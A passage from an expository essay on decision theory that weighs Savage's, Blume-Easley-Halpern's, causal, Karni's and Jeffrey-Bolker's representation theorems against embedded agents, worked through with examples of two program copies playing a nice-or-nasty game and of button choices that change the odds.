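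In an early version of *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) quote Savage's definition of a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". If the agent is part of the world, its act is surely a relevant aspect. A full description of a world containing the two program copies therefore specifies what both do. The table shows the first copy's utility in each of the four possible states, with its act listed first.

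| | Nice, nice | Nice, nasty | Nasty, nice | Nasty, nasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First copy nice** | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| **First copy nasty** | – | – | 7 | 1 |

The dashes mark impossible combinations. In a world where the first copy is nice, its being nasty has no outcome. Savage needs an entry in every cell, but each column here has only one, so the copy cannot compare its two acts in any state. Ignoring the impossible combinations leaves only one function from states to outcomes, the one that gives each state the outcome it already contains. With only one act to rank, the agent cannot prefer one act to another, so P5 fails.

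Savage meant states to cover only what the agent does not control, so the natural reply is to leave the agent's act out of the state. That works for Alexei, who is outside his video game. For the copies, we can return to the original table, in which the state specifies only what the second copy does and every cell is possible. But that state omits the shared program that makes the two acts tend to match. If we put the program and its input back into the state, they may again settle the first copy's act, as a complete description of the past would in a deterministic world. If we leave them out, the first copy's act remains correlated with the state, which causes trouble for P2.

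### Ranking acts nobody could perform

Suppose the state excludes the agent's own act. The first copy then faces two states, one in which the second copy is nice and one in which it is nasty. If outcomes record what both copies do, there are four outcomes and therefore sixteen functions from states to outcomes. Twelve of these are contradictory, because they assign an outcome such as "both are nice" to a state in which the second copy is nasty. Two of the other four would require the first copy to see the second copy's choice before making its own. The first copy can perform only the remaining two, but Savage's theorem requires it to rank all sixteen.

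Describing outcomes more coarsely could reduce the contradictions, but P3 requires finer descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so "I drink lemonade" does not have the same value in every state. To satisfy P3, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the rectangular field assumption then requires an act that produces this outcome in a state where the weather is cold.

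P2 raises the same problem. If we reconcile it with Allais's example by including the disappointment in the outcome, Savage's framework requires a constant act that produces that disappointment in every state. But an act that pays nothing in every state is not a gamble, so someone who chose it could not be disappointed at having lost one.

The problem gets worse quickly as we add detail. Suppose the value of the first copy's outcomes also depends on whether anyone reads the logs. There are now four states and eight outcomes, which makes 4,096 functions. Only sixteen of these are free of contradiction, so the share has dropped from a quarter to 1 in 256, and the copy can still perform only two.

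Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that some, including James Joyce, consider it the main problem with Savage's result, and also cite James Dreier's argument that it is not so important. Gaifman and Liu argue that the extra acts can't be defended as mere thought experiments, because John would have to do more than imagine the miraculous six-egg omelet. He would have to take it seriously enough to weigh it against the real possibilities and give it a utility. I find this persuasive, and a trained program presents a further difficulty. Someone who infers its preferences from its behaviour can never watch it choose an impossible act, so much of the evidence the theorem requires cannot exist.

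### When acts bear on states

The sure-thing principle can fail even if the agent is willing to rank impossible acts. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and event E has probability 0.5 if the agent presses left and 0.2 if the agent presses right. In E, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. Outside E, both buttons are worth the same amount, which is 10 in one version of the choice and −10 in another.

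| | In E | Outside E, first case | Outside E, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| **Right** | 0 | 10 | −10 |

In the first case, left is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 and right is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so right is better. In the second case, left is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 and right is worth −8, so left is better. Only the common outcome has changed, but the preference has reversed, which P2 forbids.

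This agent's preferences are not strange, because pressing left makes E more likely, which is a drawback when the outcome outside E is wonderful and an advantage when it is terrible. But no single probability for E fits both preferences. If P(E) is the same for both buttons, the common outcome adds the same amount to each, so right can be better only if P(E) × 0 exceeds P(E) × 1, which is impossible. This failure is of the most serious grade because the theorem does not apply to these preferences on this table.

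Such cases are common. The encyclopedia's example is a smoker deciding whether to quit, who might naturally take the states to be different lengths of life. Economists study others as "moral hazard", such as a manager whose effort affects the chance of a profit. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that preferences violate Savage's axioms if the probabilities of states depend on the act and the utilities do not. If the utilities also depend on the act, because effort lowers the manager's utility, the two kinds of dependence can cancel out, leaving preferences that satisfy the axioms. An observer who applied Savage's theorem to those preferences would find a single probability for profit and no sign that the manager expects effort to make a difference.

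For the program copies, the second copy is nice with probability 0.9 if the first is nice, and with probability 0.1 if the first is nasty. An agent that follows the evidential rule will treat these probabilities like those for the buttons, but one that follows the causal rule will not, because the first copy's act is only evidence about the second's and does not influence it. Both agents will reverse their preference between the buttons if pressing left helps to cause E, so P2 can fail even for an agent that follows the causal rule.

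### Redescribing the states

The usual fix is to choose states that do not depend on what the agent does. We define each state by whether E would happen if the agent pressed left and whether it would happen if the agent pressed right, rather than by whether E happens. This gives four states. The probabilities in the table are for the case where these two facts are independent, but any probabilities that give E a total of 0.5 under left and 0.2 under right would also work.

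| | E either way (0.1) | E only if left (0.4) | E only if right (0.1) | E neither way (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left, first case** | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **Right, first case** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Left, second case** | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| **Right, second case** | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The expected utilities are still 5.5 and 8 in the first case, and −4.5 and −8 in the second. But the reversal no longer violates P2, because the two buttons now share an outcome only in the last column, and the change from 10 to −10 also affects the two middle columns. For the smoker, the corresponding states would describe how his body would react to smoking, not how long he will live.

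According to the encyclopedia, this makes Savage's method circular. The theorem was supposed to let a theorist infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but to set up the table, the theorist must already know which states the agent believes are independent of its acts. An outsider who doesn't know whether the agent thinks pressing left affects E can't tell whether to use two columns or four.

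For the copies, the repair fails even if we have this information. Neither copy influences the other, so on a causal reading the second copy would do the same thing whatever the first did. The only states are then "nice either way" and "nasty either way". But both copies run the same program, so the first copy still assigns "nice either way" a probability of 0.9 if it is nice itself and 0.1 if it is not. The new states are therefore as strongly correlated with its act as the old ones were.

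We could instead take the states to be "the copies match" and "the copies differ". The copies match with probability 0.9 whichever act the first copy chooses, so the states are again probabilistically independent of the act.

| | Match (0.9) | Differ (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First copy nice** | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **First copy nasty** | 1 | 7 | 1.6 |

Being nice is the better act in this table, whereas being nasty is better in each column of the original. But if we hold the second copy's act fixed, the first copy controls whether the two match. Choosing between the tables therefore means deciding what the first copy controls, which is the main point in dispute between the evidential and causal rules. Savage's postulates do not settle it, because they apply only once the theorist has chosen the states.

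### Two constant acts instead of all of them

Gaifman and Liu address the impossible acts by showing that the theorem needs only two constant acts that the agent does not consider equally good, provided we assign utilities only to acts with finitely many possible outcomes. They think this limit matters little, since real decisions involve finitely many options and consequences. Their proof also drops a technical assumption about infinite combinations of events, so a countable set of events is enough.

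Their method gives each outcome a utility using only states in which it can occur. Suppose I plan to fly to a nearby city, and the flight has a probability of 0.8 of going ahead. "I arrive by plane" makes no sense in the state where the airline cancels the flight. We take the two constant acts to be worth 0 and 1, and form an act that gives "I arrive by plane" if the flight goes ahead and the outcome worth 0 if it does not. Suppose I am indifferent between this act and one that gives the outcome worth 1 with probability 0.6 and the outcome worth 0 otherwise. The utility of arriving by plane is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

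This is an improvement, because we can often find two outcomes that make sense in every state, such as two sums of money paid by someone outside the situation. But the agent must still rank acts that combine parts of other acts. If the acts include "nice" and "nasty", they also include the act that is nice when the second copy is nice and nasty otherwise. The first copy cannot carry out that act without seeing the second copy's choice. The result also keeps P2, and with it the requirement that each state have the same probability under every act. It doesn't help if states contain the agent's own act, because each state then already fixes what happens, yet the two constant acts would have to give different outcomes in it.

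### Acts as programs

A more radical repair is to stop taking states and outcomes as given. In the later version of *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start from what an agent can describe itself as doing. The agent has basic choices, such as buying shares or buying bonds, and tests, such as whether the broker recommends shares. It combines these into programs of the form "if the test is true, do a, otherwise do b", which can be nested. The agent ranks all these programs, or only a subset that interests the theorist.

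Their main axiom, cancellation, applies when two lists of programs lead to the same basic choices the same number of times, however the tests turn out. The agent then cannot prefer every program in the first list to the program paired with it in the second.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| **First pair** | if t then a, else c | if t then b, else c |
| **Second pair** | if t then b, else d | if t then a, else d |

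Both lists include a once and b once if t is true, and c once and d once if t is false. An agent that prefers the first program on the left to the first on the right must therefore not prefer the second on the left to the second on the right. So its preference between a and b when t is true cannot depend on whether it would do c or d when t is false, which is the sure-thing principle again.

Blume and colleagues prove that an agent whose preferences are complete and satisfy cancellation maximizes expected utility for some sets of states and outcomes, with one probability function and one utility function. The states can be the possible combinations of answers to the tests, so n basic tests give at most 2ⁿ states. If the preferences are incomplete, a stronger form of cancellation yields a representation that may need several probability or utility functions. The agent then ranks one program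 at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every admissible pair of probability and utility functions.

This approach doesn't require the agent to share the theorist's view of the world. In an experiment that the 2018 version discusses, 18% of participants preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients survived each treatment, and 44% did when they read the equivalent figures for how many died. On Savage's approach, a theorist would normally treat the two descriptions as the same event. In this approach, they are different tests unless the agent recognizes that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" mean the same thing.

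It also suits an embedded agent in one important way, because the theorist can leave out any program the agent could not run. The price is that the theorem determines much less about belief. Blume and colleagues consider an agent with one test and two basic choices, which ranks its programs in this order:

a ≻ (if t then a, else b) ≻ (if t then b, else a) ≻ b.

Any probability for t above 1/2 fits, whether 0.51 or 0.99, combined with any utilities that rank a's outcome above b's. Savage gets exact probabilities only because his agent ranks uncountably many acts. Blume and colleagues also acknowledge that the outcomes are part of the representation, so describing the agent in terms of beliefs and desires makes sense only if there is an independent reason for choosing those outcomes.

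If the first of the two copies can't test what the second will do, its only programs are "nice" and "nasty". Suppose it prefers "nice". The theorem can represent this preference with one state and two outcomes, in which "nice" has the higher utility. The 0.9 doesn't appear in this representation, although it may be the whole reason for the preference. If we add the test "the second copy is nice", the representation can include the belief, but cancellation then requires the agent's preferences given that the second copy is nice to be independent of what the agent would do if it isn't. This independence may fail, because which program the first copy runs is evidence about the result of the test. There is also a timing problem if both copies run "if the other is nice, be nice, otherwise be nasty", since each has to wait for the other to act first.

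### Beliefs about causal models

Another way to handle acts that affect states is to make the agent's beliefs about causes part of the theorem, as Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) do in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*. They use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and distinguish observing a variable's value from intervening to set it. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one. To represent the intervention do(a), we set the act to a and delete every arrow into the act.

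The agent may not know which causal graph is correct, so it assigns a probability P(g) to each graph g it considers possible. On their theorem, it ranks acts by

U(a) = Σ u(c) × Σ P(g) × P(c | do(a), g),

where the first sum runs over outcomes c and the second over graphs. The probability of an outcome can therefore vary with the act.

Suppose the agent in the button example assigns probability 1/2 to each of two graphs. In the first, the button influences E, which has probability 0.5 after left and 0.2 after right. In the second, it does not, and E has probability 0.35 either way. Overall, E has probability 0.425 if the agent presses left and 0.275 if it presses right. When the common outcome is 10, left is worth 6.175 and right 7.25. When it is −10, left is worth −5.325 and right −7.25. The preference still reverses, so the formula allows for the influence that P2 excluded. If the agent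 were certain of the second graph, left would be better by 0.35 in both cases.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues derive their result from the axioms of the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith rather than Savage's, and consider only problems with finitely many acts and a best and a worst outcome. The axioms provide "standard events" of every probability from 0 to 1, which are independent of the events the agent wants to assess. These serve as an ideal randomizing device, which an embedded agent may not have, as the absent-minded driver showed. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues also add an axiom that choosing an act is intervening on the true causal model. The theorist therefore assumes the causal structure of choice, whereas Savage hoped to infer beliefs from preferences alone.

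For the two copies, this axiom removes the belief we wanted to represent. The shared program is a common cause of both acts. An intervention on the first copy's act deletes the arrow from the program to that act, so the second copy is nice with the same probability whether the first is nice or nasty, and being nasty is better. The causal rule recommends this too, but the rule is now part of the framework, so someone who prefers the evidential rule cannot state the disagreement. We could let the agent intervene on the shared program instead of on its own act. But the theorem does not specify which variable the agent sets, and this is the hard part for an agent whose choices are themselves the output of a program.

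### The convention behind Savage's unique probability

Even where all six postulates hold, the unique probability function is weaker evidence of the agent's beliefs than it seems. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) argues that the function is unique only by the convention that a constant act has the same utility in every state. P3 requires only that the agent rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which it can do even if all of them matter less to it in some states than in others.

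Suppose a program ranks bets on whether its own server will fail, and two observers try to work out what it believes. The first thinks the program assigns failure a probability of 0.5 and values prizes equally in both states. The second thinks it assigns failure a probability of 0.75 but values any prize only a third as much if the server fails, perhaps because the program could do less with the prize then. The table shows each prize as the utility the first observer assigns it.

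| | Server fails | Server stays up | First observer's total | Second observer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | 6 | 2 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 |
| **Bet B** | 3 | 4 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 |

The second observer's totals are always half the first's, so both predict the same choice between any two bets, and no further bets on the server can show who is right. In general, the ranking of acts stays the same if we pick any positive number γ(s) for each state s, divide the utilities in that state by γ(s), multiply its probability by γ(s), and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Here γ is 3 if the server fails and 1 if it doesn't. Savage's theorem gives the first observer's answer only because it allows only utility functions that are the same in every state.

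Baccelli shows that if an agent gives every state some probability above zero, we can describe it as having any other nonzero probabilities, including equal ones for all states. We could then describe all such agents as sharing the same beliefs and differing only in how much they care about each state. We also cannot tell from an agent's bets whether it thinks a state is impossible or doesn't care what it gets in that state. Baccelli argues that stricter versions of Savage's axioms would not help, because preferences between acts cannot express the assumption that utility is the same in every state. The agent's values are better determined than its beliefs, since the order of the outcomes and the ratios between their utility differences stay the same in each non-null state.

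Attributing the wrong probabilities to an agent can matter even if we only want to predict its behaviour. Karni reports that when clients can influence their own risks, an insurer who makes this mistake may describe a client's present preferences correctly but mispredict how they will change with new information. The insurer may then offer a policy that the client will accept but that gives the client the wrong incentives. Someone who audits a program in one setting could make the same error when using the result to predict what the program will do after it learns something new.

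Karni's own theory replaces Savage's states with "effects", whose probabilities may depend on what the agent does. The agent ranks plans that specify an action and a bet for each observation it might make. In one of his examples, the observation is a cholesterol test, the action is a diet and exercise regimen, the effect is the person's later health, and the bet is an insurance policy. Some bets pay just enough to make up for the direct impact of each effect on the agent's well-being. Karni identifies these bets from the agent's preferences, so he does not have to assume that utility is constant. The preferences also determine a separate set of probabilities for each action.

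This is close to what the two copies need, because bets on the second copy could show that the first gives the second a 0.9 chance of being nice if the first is nice, and a 0.1 chance if the first is not. But the theory has demanding conditions of its own. The actions must form a continuum, like the settings of a dial rather than two separate buttons, and how strongly the agent prefers one sum of money to another, given an effect, must not depend on its action. The theory also gives the agent probabilities only for effects and observations, not for its own acts. Jeffrey and Bolker drop the division into acts, states and outcomes, and let the agent rank propositions about all three.

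## Ranking propositions: Jeffrey and Bolker

Jeffrey's agent assigns both a probability and a desirability to the same propositions, such as "it rains", "the second copy is nice" and "I do X". Joyce explains in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) that preferring one proposition to another means that the agent would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. It can therefore prefer rain to snow without being able to bring about either. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this treatment of acts as the uncomfortable part of the theory, because the agent seems to assess its own options from a third-person perspective. That perspective is more natural for an embedded agent, whose acts are facts in the world it models.

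### One algebra of propositions

In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "A or B" is the union of the two sets, "A and B" is their overlap, and "not A" is the set of every world outside A. A set of propositions closed under these operations is a Boolean algebra. It includes a proposition T that is true in every world and an impossible proposition that is true in none. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one.

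Bolker's theorem requires an algebra that is complete and atomless. An algebra is complete if, for any collection of mutually incompatible propositions in it, it also contains the proposition that one of them is true. It is atomless if every possible proposition in it splits into finer ones. In Broome's example, "I have a refreshing swim with friends" splits into swimming with cramp and swimming without it, and swimming with cramp splits again according to whether the swimmer drowns.

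The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. If A₁, …, Aₙ are incompatible and together exhaust A, then

U(A) = P(A₁ | A)U(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ | A)U(Aₙ).

Suppose that a swimmer who gets a cramp drowns with probability 0.02, and that drowning is worth −1000 and surviving a cramp is worth 0. Swimming with a cramp is then worth 0.02 × −1000 + 0.98 × 0 = −20. If the probability of a cramp is 0.1 and swimming without one is worth 10, swimming is worth 0.1 × −20 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

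The encyclopedia defends atomlessness on the grounds that we can always split a proposition further according to how some coin would land. However finely we split, the desirability of each resulting proposition still depends on the agent's beliefs, so the framework has no equivalent of Savage's outcomes, and no proposition describes just one complete world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) builds on the framework to model agents that refine their values as well as their factual beliefs, and proves a value-of-information theorem for such refinements.

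The formula gives the same answer however we divide a proposition, a property Joyce calls partition invariance. In Savage's framework, the theorist had to choose between a table with the columns "second copy nice" and "second copy nasty" and one with the columns "match" and "differ", and the two tables favoured different acts. Jeffrey's formula gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 for "the first copy is nice" and 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6 for "the first copy is nasty" with either set of columns. Joyce argues that only a partition-invariant theory can handle real decisions, in which people never describe outcomes in full detail. The dispute about what the first copy controls remains, but it is now about the decision rule, and whether ranking acts by desirability confuses evidence with cause.

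### The axioms

The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy three further axioms.

- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each of them.
- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are mutually incompatible, A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is as good as "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B.
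- Continuity: suppose a sequence of propositions, each implying the next or each implied by the next, converges on A, and A ranks strictly between B and C. From some point on, every proposition in the sequence also ranks strictly between B and C.

Under averaging, an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must rank "I go to Bangkok or Cardiff" between the two. Impartiality is harder to understand, but it supports a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are both worth 2, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and C is worth 8 and has probability 0.2. "A or C" is then worth (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 8)/0.5 = 4.4, and "B or C" is worth (0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 8)/0.3 = 6. The second value is higher because B is less probable than A and so lowers the average less. The disjunctions are equally good only if A and B are equally probable, and impartiality ensures that the test gives the same result whichever third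 proposition we use.

Jeffrey said of impartiality that "the axiom is there because we need it", as quoted in the encyclopedia. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that the explanation of the test already relies on expected utility, but he thinks Savage's P4, which serves the same purpose using bets, has exactly the same problem.

### Desirability as a quotient

Bolker published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreted it for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). His existence theorem states that if a ranking on a complete atomless algebra satisfies the axioms, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure V such that

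A ≽ B exactly when V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

A signed measure adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does, but it can be negative. Desirability is U(A) = V(A)/P(A). The table shows this calculation for the two copies, assuming the first copy gives probability 0.5 to being nice itself.

| Proposition | P | V | U = V/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both nice** | 0.45 | 2.25 | 5 |
| **First nice, second nasty** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
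| **First nasty, second nice** | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7 |
| **Both nasty** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| **First nice** | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| **First nasty** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| **Second nice** | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| **T** | 1 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

In the P and V columns, the entries in the last four rows are sums of entries in the first four. The belief that the copies usually match, which Savage's framework could not express, is an ordinary conditional probability, 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

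The essay *probability is real and value is complex* turns this into a picture, which it credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition A is an arrow with horizontal component P(A) and vertical component V(A), so its slope is its desirability. If A and B are incompatible, we get the arrow for "A or B" by joining their arrows tip to tail. Its slope lies between the two original slopes, as averaging requires. Suppose two arrows have the same slope, and we add the same third arrow, with a different slope, to each. The resulting arrows have equal slopes only if the first two have the same length. Impartiality relies on this test.

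Averaging also excludes propositions with probability zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as good as A, even if A were better than B. Bolker therefore leaves such propositions out of the ranking, including any act the agent is certain it will not perform.

In *The Logic of Decision*, a set of notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) considers what remains without impartiality. There is still a function J(x, A) that is additive over incompatible propositions and increases with x. The desirability of A is the x for which J(x, A) = 0. Impartiality holds exactly when we can write J(x, A) as xP(A) − V(A).

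An example shows what this excludes. Let J be x for A, x³ for B, x − 2 for C and x − 4 for D. Then A and B have desirability 0, C has 2 and D has 4. "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 1, so the test with C implies that A and B are equally probable. But "A or D" has desirability 2 and "B or D" only about 1.38, so the test with D implies that A is less probable than B. These desirabilities satisfy averaging, but no single probability function is consistent with them all.

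Bolker calls impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" and asks how much decision theory could achieve without it. The axiom therefore restores some of the structure of the older theorems, though it only constrains how the agent ranks propositions already in the algebra.

### Why averaging is weaker than independence

Independence implies that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, whatever the proportions. Averaging is similar but, as Broome explains, much weaker. When two propositions combine into "A or B", their relative probabilities stay the same, and the theorist cannot assign new ones. Independence also has consequences for mixtures with a shared third lottery, and averaging has no counterpart to these.

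Broome gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin cannot determine the weather, so to rank this gamble, an agent has to imagine causal relations it does not believe in. Jeffrey's agent instead ranks the proposition "the coin lands heads and the weather is fine" using its actual beliefs about coins and weather. Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

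In the example of the two copies, Savage's framework requires the first copy to rank sixteen functions from states to outcomes, twelve of them contradictory. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, the copy ranks propositions instead. The four possible combinations of acts generate fifteen propositions besides the impossible one, and all fifteen are consistent. If the copy also cares whether anyone reads the logs, there are 255 such propositions, all consistent, while only sixteen of Savage's 4,096 functions are. An atomless algebra contains infinitely many propositions, but splitting propositions further never introduces a contradiction.

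The case of the parent with one car to give away is also easier to describe. "A fair toss decides" splits into "the son gets the car after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss". The parent can prefer both of these to any outcome in which they simply pick a child, and so can rank the toss above picking without violating averaging. The parent never has to rank a lottery in which a fair toss is certain to favour the son. Similarly, averaging does not require tossing a coin between two buttons to rank between settling on one and settling on the other, because the toss is a third proposition incompatible with both.

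Jeffrey and Bolker's theory also accommodates the choice between pressing left and pressing right, which violated the sure-thing principle. The probability of event E may depend on which button the agent presses, so all the options can belong to one ranking, whatever the outcome outside E is worth. The most serious of Savage's failures therefore does not arise here. According to the encyclopedia, averaging does not directly conflict with Allais's preferences either. It forbids ranking "A or B" above both A and B, or below both.

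### Rich and austere

A view called subjective naturalism sets two conditions for describing an agent as part of nature. The description should be rich, including every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, among them "I will do X" and propositions about its own future beliefs. It should also be austere, excluding whatever the agent considers impossible. Defenders of the view argue that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework meets both conditions and Savage's meets neither. Savage's agent has no probabilities for its own acts, and it has to rank acts such as one that brings about a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they believe cannot occur.

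One reply is that Savage's terms are more flexible than this suggests. An "act" can be anything the agent ranks, and a "state" can be whatever combines with an act to produce a consequence, so a state need not be a state of the outside world. This may allow beliefs about oneself, but it does not help with austerity, since the agent must still rank every function from states to consequences. And if the states include the act under consideration, most cells of the table become impossible, as they did for the two copies.

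Another reply is that the framework requires the agent to rank more than its options. It has to rank a large, logically structured set of propositions, including odd ones such as "the first copy is nice or nobody reads the logs". This objection has some force, especially for an observer. We can watch a program choose between being nice and being nasty, but no choice directly reveals whether it would rather learn that the second copy is nice or that nobody will read the logs. Bolker's theorem avoids a problem with Savage's, which requires preferences that nobody could ever reveal because the options are contradictory. The preferences Bolker's theorem requires make sense, but they mostly concern news, so evidence of them has to come from something other than choices.

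A third difficulty concerns richness. Suppose an agent wakes on seven successive days with no memory of the previous ones, and each day picks one of two envelopes. On the first day, $100 is in an envelope selected at random. On each later day, it is in the envelope the agent did not pick the day before. The agent cannot randomize, so it picks the same envelope every day. If it gives probability 1/2 to "the money is in envelope 1 today" and ignores its own act, it expects to win $350 over the week by picking envelope 1. In fact it can win only on the first day, so it wins $50 on average.

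A critic concludes that this proposition has no sensible probability, because it can be true on one day and false on another within the same experiment. But part of the trouble comes from leaving the agent's act out of the calculation. Given that the agent picks envelope 1, and that today is equally likely to be any of the seven days, the probability that the money is there is 1/2 × 1/7 = 1/14. Picking it is therefore worth about $7.14 a day, or $50 a week, which is correct. The same holds for envelope 2. Jeffrey's framework allows this reasoning if we can give "today" a precise enough meaning for the proposition to belong in the algebra, and philosophers disagree about whether we can.

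### Two descriptions of the same agent

The framework's main cost is that preferences determine less about belief. Bolker's uniqueness theorem, in Broome's version, states that P′ and V′ represent the same preferences as P and V exactly when

V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

where ad − bc > 0, cV(T) + d = 1, and cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A in the ranking. The first condition keeps the ranking from reversing. The other two ensure that the new probabilities add up to 1 and are positive.

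The theorem is easier to use if we set the desirability of T to 0. Then b = 0 and d = 1, and the new functions are

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A)/(1 + cU(A)).

The number a only changes the unit of desirability, as in the other theorems. A positive c makes good propositions more probable and bad ones less probable, and a negative c does the reverse. In both cases, the desirabilities change to compensate.

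Let A be "I do X". Suppose A has probability 0.5 and desirability 1, and "not A" has probability 0.5 and desirability −1. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, we get the following.

| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I do X** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| **I do not do X** | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The agent has no idea whether it will do X on one description, and is fairly confident that it will on the other. Both give T a desirability of 0 and yield the same ranking of all propositions in the algebra, provided that no proposition had a desirability of −2 or lower to begin with. So an observer who knows all of an agent's preferences may still not know what the agent expects to do.

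The descriptions can also disagree about whether the agent's acts are evidence about the world. In an example from *probability is real and value is complex*, an agent can take a left or a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). Suppose the agent gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4. The last two columns show the result with a = 1 and c = −0.5.

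| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left path, Left World** | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| **Right path, Left World** | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| **Left path, Right World** | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| **Right path, Right World** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

At first, the path and the world are independent. After the transformation, Right World has probability 5/7 given the left path and 1/3 given the right path, so the agent seems to think that going left is evidence of being in Right World. It still prefers the left path, whose desirability rises from 0.25 to about 0.29, while that of the right path rises from −0.25 to about −0.22. A commenter on the essay doubts that the picture suits decision-making if it can create correlations between acts and hidden facts. The author agrees that this is peculiar, but replies that it follows from the axioms and that Savage's axioms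 exclude it only by cheating.

Some beliefs cannot be reinterpreted. Broome observes that the transformation cannot change the probability of a proposition A that is as good as T, since U(A) is then 0. It also preserves the ratio of the probabilities of two equally good propositions, because it multiplies both by the same number. For the two copies, c = 0.2 raises the probability that the second copy is nice from 0.9 to about 0.97 if the first is nice, and from 0.1 to about 0.25 if the first is nasty. With c = −0.2, these probabilities fall to 0.77 and 0.02 instead. No permitted value of c removes the correlation in this case, so we can infer from the preferences that the first copy expects a match, but not how strongly.

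This is a failure of the third grade, in which the theorem applies but establishes less. It does not affect predictions about an agent that follows the evidential rule, even after the agent learns something. If the agent learns B, it compares its acts by the desirability of "I do X and B" and "I do Y and B", and both descriptions already rank these propositions the same way. The causal rule also uses probabilities that the ranking may not determine.

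### Utility without upper or lower limit

Desirabilities that are unbounded both above and below make the probabilities unique, because 1 + cU(A) must be positive for every proposition A. If desirabilities reach 10 and −10, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the probability of "I do X" in the first example can range only from 0.45 to 0.55. If they reach 100 and −100, it can range only from 0.495 to 0.505. If they have no bound in either direction, c must be 0.

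It is not enough for desirabilities to be unbounded in only one direction. If they have no upper limit and the lowest is −1, we can set c = 0.5, which makes every new desirability less than 2. For example, an original desirability of a million becomes 1.999996. Broome therefore warns against reading unboundedness as extreme desirability.

Joyce thinks rational agents should never have preferences unbounded in both directions. His reason is the St. Petersburg paradox, in which someone combines ever better prizes into a gamble with infinite expected utility. Broome replies that nobody can construct this gamble in Jeffrey's framework, because the theorist would have to choose the probabilities of the prizes. The agent's own beliefs could still produce an infinite expected utility, but averaging rules out infinite values of V. An agent with unbounded preferences must therefore consider the extreme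 propositions improbable enough to keep expected utility finite.

Broome points out that we lack an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded in both directions. Having no best and no worst proposition is necessary for this but not sufficient. No finite record of a program's preferences could show that they are unbounded, so an auditor would have to assume the property that makes the probabilities unique.

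### A separate ranking of beliefs

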